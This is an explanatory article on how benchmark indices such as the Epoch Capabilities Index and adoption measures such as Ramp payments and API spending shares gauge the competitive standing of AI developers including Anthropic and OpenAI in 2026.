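# Benchmark scores and real-world adoption as measures of an AI developer's competitive position

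## What benchmarks and adoption figures measure

People use benchmark scores and adoption to judge which artificial intelligence (AI) developer is ahead. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which testers use to compare many models on the same tasks. Adoption is the actual use of a developer's models, which analysts measure in users, paying customers, volume of text or money. Both bear on a developer's competitive position, which is how it compares with rivals in what it can supply, what it sells, and how likely it is to keep both.

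In November 2026, benchmark scores and adoption figures gave different pictures of two leading developers, Anthropic (which makes the Claude models) and OpenAI (which makes the GPT models and ChatGPT). Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that it scored a record 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research group Epoch AI calculates by combining results from many benchmarks into one number. By 17 November OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied it, and Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, listed the two models at the top of the index.

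Buyers were less evenly split. Kharazian (2026), in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, found that 44.8% of US businesses using the payments company Ramp paid Anthropic through it in October, and 40.6% paid OpenAI. These figures cover only Ramp's customers. Menlo Ventures (2026), a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic, estimated in *2026: The State of Enterprise AI* that Anthropic received 55% of what businesses spend on model APIs and OpenAI received 31%. Businesses use these interfaces to call a model from their own software, and pay by the amount of text.

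| Measure | Date | Anthropic | OpenAI | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index, best model | 11–17 November 2026 | 174 (Claude Fable 5.2) | roughly level (GPT-6.2 Astra) | Bogaart and colleagues; Hong |
| Share of US businesses on Ramp that pay the developer | October 2026 | 44.8% | 40.6% | Kharazian |
| Share of enterprise API spending | estimate of 3 November 2026 | 55% | 31% | Menlo Ventures |

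Ramp's shares overlap because a business can pay several developers. Only 56.8% of Ramp's businesses paid for any AI in October, but the shares that paid Anthropic and OpenAI, 44.8% and 40.6%, add up to 85.4%. At least 28.6% of the businesses, or half of the AI buyers, must therefore have paid both. Menlo's percentages divide up one sum of money, so when one developer's share rises, the others' combined share falls by the same amount.

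The dates do not match either. Ramp's October figures include no payments for Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra, because neither was on sale yet. But scores were also close in October, when Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* of 23 October that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra were tied for first on the ECI. The two companies therefore scored about the same in both months, while Menlo estimates that Anthropic received about $1.77 in API spending for every dollar that went to OpenAI.

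Whether that is a contradiction depends on which of three things "ahead" means: how good a model the developer can offer, what hold it has on buyers (who uses the models, who pays, and how much), or how likely it is to still have that quality and those buyers in a year or two. A company can have the best model and few customers, and a company that already sells software to an office can also sell it a mediocre model.

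Benchmarks are evidence of the quality of what a developer supplies, and adoption figures are evidence of its hold on buyers. Staying power has no direct measure, so analysts must infer it from changes in the other two, which can be fast. Menlo estimates that Google's share of enterprise API spending fell from 21% to 9% in a year. The share of Ramp's businesses held by SpaceXAI, the maker of the Grok models, rose from 4.1% to 6.3% in a month. Epoch AI finds that the best ECI score has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models (models that work through a problem before answering) appeared in September 2024. Fable 5.2 beat the previous record, GPT-6 Astra's 169, by five points, or a little over four months of progress at that rate, but OpenAI caught up in about a week.

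### From test questions to a score

*Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), a review of problems in AI evaluation, uses Raji and colleagues' definition of a benchmark as a set of test data and a performance metric that a community of researchers adopts as a shared way to compare models. A tester gives each model the same questions and records what happens. Stanford AIMS Lab teaches this as a table of results with one row per model and one column per question. The usual score is the average along a row, so a model that solves 120 of 200 problems gets 60%. Some tests have no answer key. For example, Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, has human graders rate the 3D scenes that models build.

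A benchmark score applies to a model at a particular setting. Most leading models let the user choose how much effort, meaning computation, goes into an answer. Artificial Analysis lists GPT-6 Astra at 57 on its Intelligence Index at maximum effort, 52 at medium and 43 at low. The 14-point gap between its low and maximum settings is larger than the three-point gap between GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at their top settings.

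A single benchmark stops being useful fairly quickly, because it cannot distinguish between good models once they all score 97%. A test on which every model scores 2% cannot distinguish between them either. Testers therefore combine several benchmarks into a composite index, in one of two main ways.

### Two ways to build a composite index

The simpler way is to average, as Artificial Analysis does by giving every model the same tests and merging the results into one number. Its *GPT-6 Astra (max)* lists nine evaluations in version 4.1.1 of its index, including business tasks, work in a computer terminal, graduate-level science questions and Humanity's Last Exam, a hard test of reasoning across academic subjects. Running GPT-6 Astra through all nine cost $3,013.

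An average score is easy to follow, but it depends on which tests it includes. When Artificial Analysis moved its Intelligence Index to version 5, GPT-6 Astra's score fell from 61 to 57, though the model had not got worse. The choice of tests can also change which model ranks first. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranks Fable 5.2 first and GPT-6.2 Astra second, while Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, rank GPT-6.2 Astra first using their own test, which covers eleven fields from chip design to law.

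Epoch AI uses a statistical model instead. It comes from item response theory, which education researchers developed to compare students who had sat different exams. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the version behind the ECI. (Google DeepMind, a rival of both companies in the table, funded the paper, and two of its five authors work there.) The formula is:

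score = σ(α × (C − D))

C is the model's ability and D is the benchmark's difficulty. The function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1 along an S-shaped curve. When ability equals difficulty, x is zero and the predicted score is 50%. The further ability rises above difficulty, the closer the score gets to 100%. The slope α sets how sharply the score rises. A benchmark whose tasks are all about equally hard has a steep slope, because a model that can do one task can do nearly all.

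Ho and colleagues estimated an ability of 2.65 for GPT-5 at its high setting and 1.77 for the older GPT-4o. On an imaginary benchmark with difficulty 2 and slope 3, GPT-5 should score σ(3 × 0.65) = σ(1.95), or 88%, and GPT-4o should score σ(3 × −0.23) = σ(−0.69), or 33%. On WinoGrande, an old common-sense test whose difficulty the paper fixes at 0 and whose slope it fixes at 1, the formula predicts 93% for GPT-5 and 85% for GPT-4o. The same difference in ability produces a score gap of more than 50 points on the first test and 8 points on the second.

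Epoch has to do the reverse and estimate abilities from scores. Suppose model A has only taken the imaginary benchmark above and scored 88%, while model B has only taken a harder one, with difficulty 3 and the same slope, and scored 40%. Solving the formula for C gives about 2.66 for model A and 2.86 for model B. Model B is therefore rated more capable, even though its score is less than half of model A's. A plain average of scores would rank model A higher.

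A computer program estimates the difficulties together with the abilities and slopes, adjusting them all until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones. This works only if enough models have scores on some of the same benchmarks, so Epoch requires at least four benchmark results before it scores a model. The original paper covered 179 models and 38 benchmarks but only 1,324 scores, about a fifth of the possible combinations. With so many scores missing, simple averages would not have been a useful way to compare the models.

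The scale is arbitrary because adding the same amount to every ability and every difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged. Epoch AI therefore picked two reference points, 130 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 for GPT-5, and set no maximum. A score has meaning only relative to other scores, so 174 means 24 points above GPT-5, somewhat more than the 20 points between the two reference models.

Ho and colleagues also acknowledge that a single number cannot fully capture what a model can do, and say they chose one for simplicity. In their results, Claude models did better than the formula predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images, while several Gemini models did better than predicted on the image benchmark. Similarly, Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gave GPT-6 Astra an overall score of 166 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1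 a score of 164, but Fable 5.1 led in software engineering by 167 to 164.

### Why a score needs its date

Bogaart and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra a score of 169, three points more than Lee had. Fable 5.1 also rose, from 164 in Lee's comparison to 166 in the October *Epoch Brief*. Epoch fits the index to all its data at once, so a new result for one model can change the scores of others that nobody has retested.

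In November Epoch also switched to a Bayesian model, which treats each ability as a range of more and less probable values. Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, explains that this gives better-justified margins of error. Bogaart and colleagues say that the switch moved scores by only about one point on average for models stronger than GPT-4, so new test results probably account for much of the rest of the change in GPT-6 Astra's score. Scores may also depend on how the model handles perfect test results, as Tim H (2026) describes in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*. The model's S-shaped curve never reaches 100%, so a perfect score would imply infinite ability, and whoever fits the model has to choose a cap just below 100%.

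At 14 points a year, three points amount to about eleven weeks of progress. Comparing Fable 5.2's 174 with GPT-6 Astra's older score of 166 gives a lead of eight points, but the two scores Epoch published together are five points apart. The new method makes it possible to estimate how certain a lead is. Bogaart and colleagues put the probability that GPT-6 Astra was more capable than Fable 5.1 at 99%, but the probability that it was more capable than Claude Opus 5.5 at only 72%.

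### The ladder of adoption measures

Adoption figures have no set formula, and "adoption" can refer to at least six quantities: people who have tried a model, active users, paying customers, tokens, spending and profit. These form a rough progression, and a developer can improve on one without improving on the next.

The broadest measure of adoption is how many people have ever tried a model. This can include millions who tried it once after a famous launch and never came back, while active users are only those who used it in some recent week or month. Adoption figures also depend on the length of that window and on who is surveyed. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) compares a McKinsey survey, in which nearly nine in ten respondents said their organisation regularly uses AI, with a US Census Bureau survey, in which 19.8% of businesses had used it in the previous two weeks. Benaich, an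 investor, cautions that the gap does not make either figure wrong, since McKinsey surveyed organisations worldwide, many of them large, while the Census Bureau surveyed a representative sample of US firms.

Active-user counts can include people who pay nothing, so a developer with a popular free chatbot can double its users without gaining any paying customers. A record of payments such as Ramp's would then show no change.

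Paying customers are better evidence of demand, but a customer count gives every business equal weight. In Ramp's data, the top 1% of businesses by AI spending spend a median of $10,200 per employee per month, while the median business spends $16.32. Kharazian estimates that the top 1% supply 80% of the revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic earn. A developer can also sign up businesses whose staff rarely use the product, which adds customers but hardly increases the amount of text it processes. Something like this happened in October, when Anthropic's customer share rose by 1.1 percentage points but spending on its tokens rose by only 0.5%, while OpenAI's customer share was flat and spending on its tokens rose by 2.1%.

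A token is the unit of text that a model reads or writes, often a piece of a word, and developers bill most business use by the token. Token counts measure work done, whether a person or a program asked for it, but not revenue, because prices differ widely and keep falling. Menlo estimates that open-source models, which anyone can download and run, account for 19% of enterprise usage and 4% of spending. If both figures describe the same market, the same amount of use brings in less than a fifth as much revenue on an open model as on a closed one. In Ramp's data, the average price per million tokens fell 21% in a month. At that pace, a developer would have to sell about 27% more tokens each month to keep its revenue level.

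Customer spending comes closest to what most people mean by commercial success, but a developer can raise it by cutting prices. OpenAI priced GPT-6.2 Astra at $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written, 20% below GPT-6 Astra. If customers use much more as a result, OpenAI's revenue will rise, but its profit may not, because every extra token requires chips and electricity. Menlo calculates that the industry earned $1.70 in revenue this year for each dollar it spent on training models, before subtracting the cost of running those models for customers.

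## The case for judging developers by adoption

In TechRadar's *What AI usage is really telling us about enterprise adoption* (August 2026), Malte Ubl, chief technology officer of the software company Vercel, argued that businesses should pay less attention to leaderboards, and that organisations building AI products learn more from how people use AI than from model rankings. Vercel has an interest in that view because it sells an AI gateway, a service that passes customers' requests on to many developers' models, and so gains when businesses use several suppliers.

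Michael Wade, who teaches strategy at the IMD business school, said in The National's *Next phase of AI race is being decided in boardrooms* (2025) that "benchmarks do not generate revenue, adoption does". Axios' *Why AI's winners won't be decided by benchmarks* (December 2025) makes the milder claim that business models and balance sheets matter at least as much as who tops the performance charts. Four arguments support this position, and a reader can accept some and reject others.

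### What buyers weigh when they choose

Economists infer what people value from what they choose and pay for, and call this revealed preference. Wade complains that popular benchmarks mostly test puzzles and abstract reasoning, while companies care whether a system is reliable, cheap, secure and easy to roll out. If a company has tried the alternatives, can buy any of them and loses money when it chooses badly, its purchase reflects a judgement of all these qualities together, which no single test provides.

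According to Ubl's figures, about 3.5% of requests need rerouting because a provider fails, responds too slowly or limits the customer's traffic. An AI agent, a program that carries out a task in many steps, may call a model 20 times in one job. If the failures are independent, a little over half of such jobs will run into at least one. Most tests leave this out, including any that only check whether the final answer is right.

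Data from Vercel's gateway shows that customers pay much more per token for some jobs than for others, which a single ranking of models from best to worst cannot show. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, handle 29% of the gateway's tokens but account for less than 4% of spending, so an average token on one costs about a tenth as much as a token on the other models, or less. Agents doing back-office work use 5% of tokens but account for 14% of spending, nearly three times the average price per token.

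Candelon, Evgeniou and colleagues (2025), in *Stop chasing AI benchmarks*, agree about what leaderboards leave out but propose a different remedy. They advise companies to test models on their own customer queries and documents, and to measure speed, cost and regulatory compliance as well as accuracy. (Two of the four work for Boston Consulting Group, and they disclose that some companies they mention have been clients of their employers.) Their example is OpenAI's o1, which led many benchmarks when it came out but did poorly on the ARC-AGI prize, a reasoning contest that limited how much computing power a model could use. But ARC-AGI is itself a benchmark, so if the trouble with tests is that they ignore cost and speed, testers can measure those too.

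The revealed-preference argument also depends on buyers choosing freely, and many do not. Employees use whatever their employer has licensed. A company that already runs on Microsoft Office may add Microsoft's Copilot assistant because it comes from the same supplier, and Wade regards that reach as Microsoft's main strength. Other companies keep the model they started with because nobody has time to compare alternatives. If data rules require a company to run the model on its own computers, even a careful buyer there cannot choose a developer that sells only online access, however good its model is.

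Automatic routing makes purchases even harder to interpret. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, describes how Copilot went from relying on OpenAI's models to sending each task to a model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Microsoft itself. A customer who pays for Copilot has not chosen among those three. In *The Two Frontiers of Intelligence*, an essay of 6 December, Microsoft's chief executive Satya Nadella (2026) writes that he has more or less stopped picking models by hand and mostly chooses how much reasoning effort to request. Whoever sets up the router then chooses the model. Nadella advises those people to build their own tests first and use the results to match models to tasks, so adoption figures partly reflect private benchmarks.

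A purchase is better evidence of quality when the buyer had reasons to choose something else. Parekh, drawing on reporting by The Information, gives an example from Microsoft. Customers complained in mid-2025 about Copilot's bugs and about how badly it automated tasks in Excel and PowerPoint. Charles Lamanna, then a president at Microsoft, proposed paying Anthropic for its models, although Microsoft had invested in OpenAI and worked with it since 2019. Lamanna says the idea was "heresy" at the time. Microsoft had strong commercial reasons to stay with OpenAI alone, so its decision to pay Anthropic is better evidence of Claude's quality than a routine renewal would be.

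People who favour adoption figures can reply that habit, bundles and long contracts are part of a developer's commercial position too. If customers find it a nuisance to leave, the developer can expect to sell to them again next year, and a rival with a slightly better model has to overcome that. This is a good argument that adoption measures a developer's hold on buyers, but it concedes that adoption may not measure quality, since a sale made because of a bundle is not evidence that the model is better. Anthropic leads in Menlo's estimate of enterprise API spending, but the figure alone cannot show whether that reflects better models, better salesmanship or both.

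### Scores too close to separate the leaders

Adoption matters more as evidence when test scores don't clearly separate the leading developers. The usual evidence that scores no longer clearly separate them comes from the *AI Index Report 2026* by Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI). The report uses Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. Arena turns the votes into ratings like those used in chess.

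In early 2023 OpenAI's best model was rated 1,322 and Google's 1,117. A year before the 2026 report, the top four models were about 97 points apart. By March 2026 the top four were within 25 points of each other: Anthropic had 1,503, xAI (now SpaceXAI) 1,495, Google 1,494 and OpenAI 1,481.

The standard chess formula turns a gap of d points into the chance that voters prefer the higher-rated model:

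chance = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

The 205-point gap in 2023 means that voters would have preferred OpenAI's model to Google's in about 76% of comparisons. With a 97-point gap, voters would prefer the higher-rated model 64% of the time. With the 22-point gap between Anthropic and OpenAI in March 2026, the figure is 53%, which is nearly even. Stanford HAI conclude that capability is "no longer a clear differentiator" and that competition is moving towards cost, reliability and usefulness. Later in the same chapter, they write more cautiously that such factors "may play a greater role in user adoption".

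Nadella reaches a similar conclusion for a different reason. He thinks today's models are already more than good enough for much everyday office work, so extra capability adds little to many well-defined business tasks, even where the models differ. His example is a system for handling trade claims that Unilever developed with Microsoft. Unilever used a leading model to set up an evaluation and to collect claims data and records of how the model worked. It then tuned open-weight models until they matched the leading model on that evaluation, at far lower cost. Some tasks do not need a language model at all. *Satya Nadella’s two frontiers of intelligence essay turns to AI costs* (Constantin, 2026) describes the "decision engines" that Microsoft and its customers use, small classifiers that pick from a fixed set of options in milliseconds and can decide whether to call a large model.

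One example from a company that sells the tools is not enough to establish how many tasks are like Unilever's. Back-office agents on Vercel's gateway are a counterexample, since businesses pay nearly three times the average price per token for them. Ubl attributes this to the work requiring more reasoning.

Part of the narrowing in the Arena figures may come from the questions people ask, because voters cannot tell two models apart on a question that both answer well. Stanford HAI also reports evidence that a high Arena rating partly reflects adaptation to the site, and that between 2% and 42% of the questions in nine widely used benchmarks are invalid. Faults like these make scores poor evidence that one model is better than another, and just as poor evidence that two models are equally good.

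Not all developers have converged, so scores can still separate the leaders from many of their rivals. The gap between the best closed model and the best open-weight model shrank to 7 points in August 2024 but had grown back to 49 by March 2026. Meta's best model had a rating of 1,335, which was 168 points behind Anthropic's, so voters would have preferred Anthropic's about 72% of the time. Ties among the leaders come and go as companies release new models, although the two companies at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index were again roughly level in November.

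When benchmark scores are close, it makes sense to judge who has the stronger business by price, reliability and sales, because similar products compete on those things. But close scores don't make market share a finer test of quality, because if two models are equally capable, a gap in their sales must come from something else.

### Paying customers are hard to fake

A developer can raise a test score without making a better model. If the training data included the test questions or answers, which researchers call contamination, the model can score well from memory. A developer can also tune a special version of its model for a leaderboard. In 2025 critics accused Meta of doing this with Llama 4 and said it might have trained on test data. Stanford HAI notes that Meta disputed this. Independent testers have also recorded worse results for some models than the developers reported.

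To fake a large base of paying customers, a developer would need thousands of other companies to spend their own money. Those companies have no reason to help it look good, and they can stop paying when a product disappoints. Nadella said in a February 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, published as *Satya Nadella*, that he watches Microsoft's revenue from running models for customers as a check on how much to build. He also said he found it interesting how few companies talked about their real revenue.

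Customers can pay for AI and still get little from it. Ubl warns about "tokenmaxxing", where staff use as much AI as possible because their employer sets targets or ranks them by usage. Amazon reportedly shut down one such internal leaderboard, and Uber capped its employees' AI spending after quickly using up the year's budget for it. Wade cites MIT research that found around 95% of companies had yet to see returns large enough to show up in their financial results. The research is a year old, but it means many businesses were paying before they knew whether the product was worth it.

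These cases weaken the argument but do not refute it. Uber did cap its spending, as one would expect of a buyer that pays for its own mistakes. But such corrections take time, so payments in the months after a launch are weaker evidence than payments from customers who have renewed once or twice.

Developers can also gain customers by selling below cost. Suppose a developer spends $4 on chips and electricity to process a million tokens, and charges $5. Its customers use 100 million tokens a month, so it takes in $500 and keeps $100. It then cuts the price to $3, and its customers triple their use. Revenue rises to $900 a month, and its market share probably rises too, whether measured by tokens or spending, but it now loses $300 a month. These are real, paying customers, but their extra use shows only that they want tokens at $3, which is less than the tokens cost to produce.

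### How sales pay for the next model

A developer can keep selling at a loss only while someone covers the losses, and some can do so for much longer than others. In its December 2025 survey, Axios wrote that OpenAI had no separate business to fund its work, so it had to borrow heavily and build products that earned money immediately. Anthropic had to grow its sales quickly or raise vast amounts of capital. Meta's existing business made so much cash that Axios thought AI could be lucrative for the company even if it never had the best models.

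The strongest claim for adoption is that it causes future success as well as indicating present success. Developers use customers' payments to buy chips and hire researchers, which leads to a better model that wins more customers. They can also learn from users' feedback. Nadella told Patel that a company needs proof that its past investment has produced demand before it invests again on a larger scale.

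Sriram Krishnan, then the White House's senior policy adviser on AI, applied the same reasoning to China in Axios' *How the White House defines the AI race with China* (2025). He argued that selling American chips there takes revenue from Chinese chipmakers such as Huawei and so slows their technical progress. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued at the same event that the sales are self-defeating because the chips help improve Chinese models.

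The causal claim is true only of adoption that brings in money. In Alibaba's *Joe Tsai on the Future of Open-Source AI* (2026), the Chinese company's chairman argues that firms that only develop open-source models struggle to earn money from them directly, and that "full-stack" firms, which also offer other technology, have the advantage. Alibaba is itself a full-stack firm. Vercel's figures also support this, since a 29% share of tokens that brings in under 4% of spending will not pay for much training. A developer can therefore have a large share of usage and still depend on another business or on investors to fund its next model.

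Money and users do not guarantee a good model either. Meta has billions of users and a very profitable business, yet its Arena ratings have been flat since early 2025. In December 2025, Wade thought Google was well placed because it controls its own models, chips and cloud. He expected Anthropic to find it harder to turn good models into widespread use without a large consumer business or its rivals' distribution. Menlo estimates that Google's share of enterprise API spending fell by more than half over the following year. By October 2026, more of Ramp's businesses were paying Anthropic than OpenAI. Among business customers, at least, distribution and money were poor predictors of adoption in 2026.

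There is some evidence that user feedback helps improve models. Stanford HAI describes a 2025 analysis by Singh and colleagues in which extra data from Arena-style conversations improved models' performance on tests derived from Arena. This gain may not carry over to other work.

Customers may also try to keep the benefit of feedback for themselves. At the World Economic Forum in Davos, Satya Nadella warned that a firm that cannot build its own know-how into a model it controls is "leaking enterprise value to some model company somewhere" (Digital Watch, transcript of *Conversation with Satya Nadella, CEO of Microsoft*, 2026). Unilever built such a model for its claims system. The leading model helped Unilever collect the data, which Unilever then used to replace that model.

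### What business leaders and officials count

Some of the best-known statements in favour of adoption are about whole economies or countries, so they do not directly show which developer is ahead.

Nadella told Patel in 2025 that a company announcing it had reached artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can) was "nonsensical benchmark hacking", and that the real benchmark was the world economy growing at 10%. At Davos in January 2026 he said that "diffusion is everything", meaning the spread of AI into ordinary use. His interviewer there, Larry Fink, the head of the investment company BlackRock, said that the ultimate winners will be the companies or countries that spread the technology fastest, not those that create it, a line often credited to Nadella. By November, Nadella was calling himself "AGI-pilled" about the effect of AI on the economy, according to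 Slashdot's *Satya Nadella Says He's AGI-Pilled Now* (2026).

In his December essay, Nadella writes that "intelligence is an input to economic growth, not a measure of it". He rejects the idea that using more AI is a success in itself, and predicts that the companies that get the most value from it will win. He tells companies to make sure they can replace any model and still improve their results. If they follow that advice, developers will find it harder to keep their customers. Microsoft would not suffer much, because it sells cloud computing and products that combine several developers' models, such as GitHub's Copilot Fusion. To make the case for Copilot Fusion, Nadella cites its first place in a benchmark, Artificial Analysis' ranking of coding agents.

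Alibaba chairman Joe Tsai takes a similar position. In September 2025 he said that there is "no such thing as winning the race" and that what matters is who can deploy AI faster (Telecom Live, *Alibaba chairman Joe Tsai says*). In March 2026 he told an audience at the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) that AI is a race among companies but should not be one between countries. The emphasis on deployment suits Alibaba, a Chinese company that gives away open models. A commentary in Fortune (2026) describes the same strategy across Chinese AI firms, which have less capital and less access to advanced chips than American firms and focus on low costs and wide use.

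American officials have defined winning by the country's market share rather than any one developer's. Krishnan said in 2025 that "the metric is market share", and suggested counting the tokens that American and rival systems process, which is hard to do for China. David Sacks, then President Trump's special adviser for AI, told a conference in June 2025 that the United States would have won if American technology made up, say, 80% of the world's computing power in five years, according to MeriTalk. An American chip running a Chinese model would count towards that 80%, although no American model developer would earn anything from it. Two months later, in Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025), Sacks was pleased that five American companies were competing closely. The American share could rise without any of the five gaining on the others.

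Sacks, who is also an AI investor, turned to benchmarks when the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026. According to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026), he called it "concerning" that a Chinese model had taken first place on a leaderboard for building web pages and was scoring at or near the frontier on others, and he used this to argue against new AI regulation in the United States. Kimi K3 had been out for one day, so no one could yet know its market share.

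## The case for judging developers by capability

Capability here means how hard a task a model can do. People who judge developers by it argue that tests measure what a developer has built, whereas sales also depend on how well the developer sells it. They add that testers can report results at once, while customers take months to act on them. For example, David Sacks could rank Kimi K3 against American models one day after its release because testers had already given them all the same tasks.

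Developers take this view, at least when they are promoting a product. In its September launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), OpenAI called the model "the world's most intelligent and aligned" and listed its results on about 40 evaluations. Forecasters such as the AI Futures Project and evaluators such as Epoch AI and METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, also rely on capability. The forecasters campaign for a slowdown in AI development, and the evaluators depend on developers for access. Most in both groups want to know how fast AI is advancing or how dangerous it is becoming, not which company will win customers, so their evidence bears on competition only indirectly.

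### The same task for every model

A company can win customers with discounts, bundles or persuasive salespeople, but none of these helps its model solve a fixed problem. If two models attempt the same 200 problems under the same conditions, any difference in their scores comes from the models or from chance, and testers can calculate how much the scores should vary by chance. A model with a true success rate of 60%, for example, will typically score within about 3.5 points of that. No similar calculation can separate the effect of a good model on market share from the effect of a good sales team.

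Test results can also embarrass the company that reports them. In OpenAI's own table, GPT-6 Astra scored 61.2 on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 65.7. Fable 5.1 also led on Humanity's Last Exam, 65.0% to 57.2%.

In practice, test conditions differ slightly between models. On ARC-AGI-3, which tests how well models learn unfamiliar environments, OpenAI reported 99.9% for Astra and 30.2% for Claude Opus 5. But OpenAI ran Astra with its own harness, the software that passes a task to a model and carries out its actions, and this harness changed two of the test's settings. On FrontierCode, a programming test, OpenAI gave Astra extra instructions about writing clean code. It also reported each model's best score at any effort setting, and warned that the product customers use may behave slightly differently.

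Two changed settings probably do not explain a 70-point gap. Small differences in method matter much more on FrontierCode's main test, where Astra scored 53.3% and Claude Fable 5 scored 53.5%. Comparing models on fixed tasks therefore works well when the gaps are large, and better still when one independent tester has run every model. It does not show that buyers care about those tasks.

### Do scores lead sales?

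Scores usually appear on the day a developer releases a model, but purchases take longer. When OpenAI published Astra's results, only a limited set of organisations could use the model. Subscribers got it over the following days, and business customers had to wait for their own administrators to switch it on. A company may then want to test the new model, rewrite the instructions it wrote for the old one and find the money. Its payments appear in data such as Ramp's even later.

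People are slow to change tools even when they don't have to buy anything. According to OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026), ChatGPT remained the default AI tool inside the company for the first few months after OpenAI released Codex, its coding agent. A company outside the AI industry, such as an insurer, will probably take longer to switch.

Capability could therefore be a leading indicator, a figure that moves before the one people want to predict. To be useful, it would also have to predict sales better than a forecaster could by extending past sales, which is hard. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, estimated that OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. If Anthropic started with a quarter of OpenAI's revenue and the two kept growing 10-fold and 3.5-fold a year, respectively, Anthropic would catch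 up in about 16 months. A forecaster could predict that from the growth rates alone. To improve on that forecast, benchmark scores would have to predict when such growth will speed up or stop.

Many leads are also too short for buyers to act on. In Epoch AI's list of record scores, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro took first place on 31 March 2025 with 144.6, and OpenAI's o3 overtook it 16 days later with 147.1. The 90% confidence ranges for the two scores overlap, so o3 may not have been the better model. A business that takes two months to choose a supplier would have missed Google's lead. A developer that keeps releasing models at or near the record gives buyers more reason to switch than one that holds the record briefly.

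The model that sets the record may not be the one that most customers need, either. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, judged that Claude Fable 5.2 is not appreciably better than Claude Opus 5.5 for most purposes. Anthropic recommends Opus 5.5 at medium effort for most tasks and Fable 5.2 for the hardest technical projects. If customers follow that advice, a record set by Fable 5.2 will not lead directly to sales of Fable 5.2.

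Benchmark scores come before sales, but that alone does not show that they predict sales. Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, believes that business spending follows capability. To test this, researchers need to compare market shares before and after many releases and account for price changes.

### Models that customers cannot buy

Sales figures don't cover models that are not on sale, and developers used such models for some of the most striking AI results of 2026. On 20 May, OpenAI announced that one of its internal models had disproved a major conjecture about the unit distance problem, which mathematicians had worked on for 80 years. The problem is to find how many pairs among a given number of points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart.

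GPT-6 Astra also helped produce new mathematics before customers could use the model. For more than a decade, mathematicians could prove only that infinitely many pairs of primes are at most 246 apart. The mathematician Julia Stadlmann had recently reduced this bound to 240. On launch day, OpenAI published a proof, made with Astra's help, that reduced it to 186.

On 6 October OpenAI released a larger set of mathematical results from another internal model. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), the company withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error, and revised fourteen others. Outsiders can find such errors in a published proof but cannot test the model that wrote it.

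Anthropic's best-known result of the year is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the company, found it with Claude. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) describes the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step. Independent mathematicians confirmed it with several checking programs a day after the announcement. Alpöge may have used a version of Claude that was already on sale, so the proof is better evidence of what Anthropic's models can do than of a hidden lead over its competitors.

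The timing of the announcement also shows how much control companies have over such evidence. According to *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (Golden, 2026), Alpöge made the discovery on a Sunday and asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about announcing it, because the company was about to sell shares to the public. Alpöge announced it that Friday, the day after the sale. The delay was short, but outsiders cannot tell how long a developer has held back results it has not yet announced.

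Developers sell some capabilities only to selected users. OpenAI's Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, but it was tested without the safeguards that OpenAI adds for customers. The version that OpenAI launched refuses to do that work, although the company planned to give defenders fuller access through a programme called Daybreak. The score therefore overstates what most customers could buy, but sales of the restricted version are a poor measure of what OpenAI had built.

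Public leaderboards, like sales figures, cannot cover unreleased models. Such models are therefore a reason to test inside the companies, but they do little to support judging developers by leaderboards rather than sales.

Internal test results can be skewed because developers usually run the tests themselves. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, from Forecasting AI Futures, examined an apparent jump in capability with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and raised the possibility that Anthropic tunes its models more heavily for the benchmarks it uses internally. That would make Anthropic's own index scores higher than Epoch's.

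One internal measure, the loss, does not depend on a choice of benchmarks. In the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token in a large body of text. Its loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next, so a lower loss means better prediction. A model that always gives the right token a probability of 1/8 has a loss of 2.08, and one that always gives it 1/6 has a loss of 1.79. Researchers often report the loss as perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss, or 8 and 6 in these examples.

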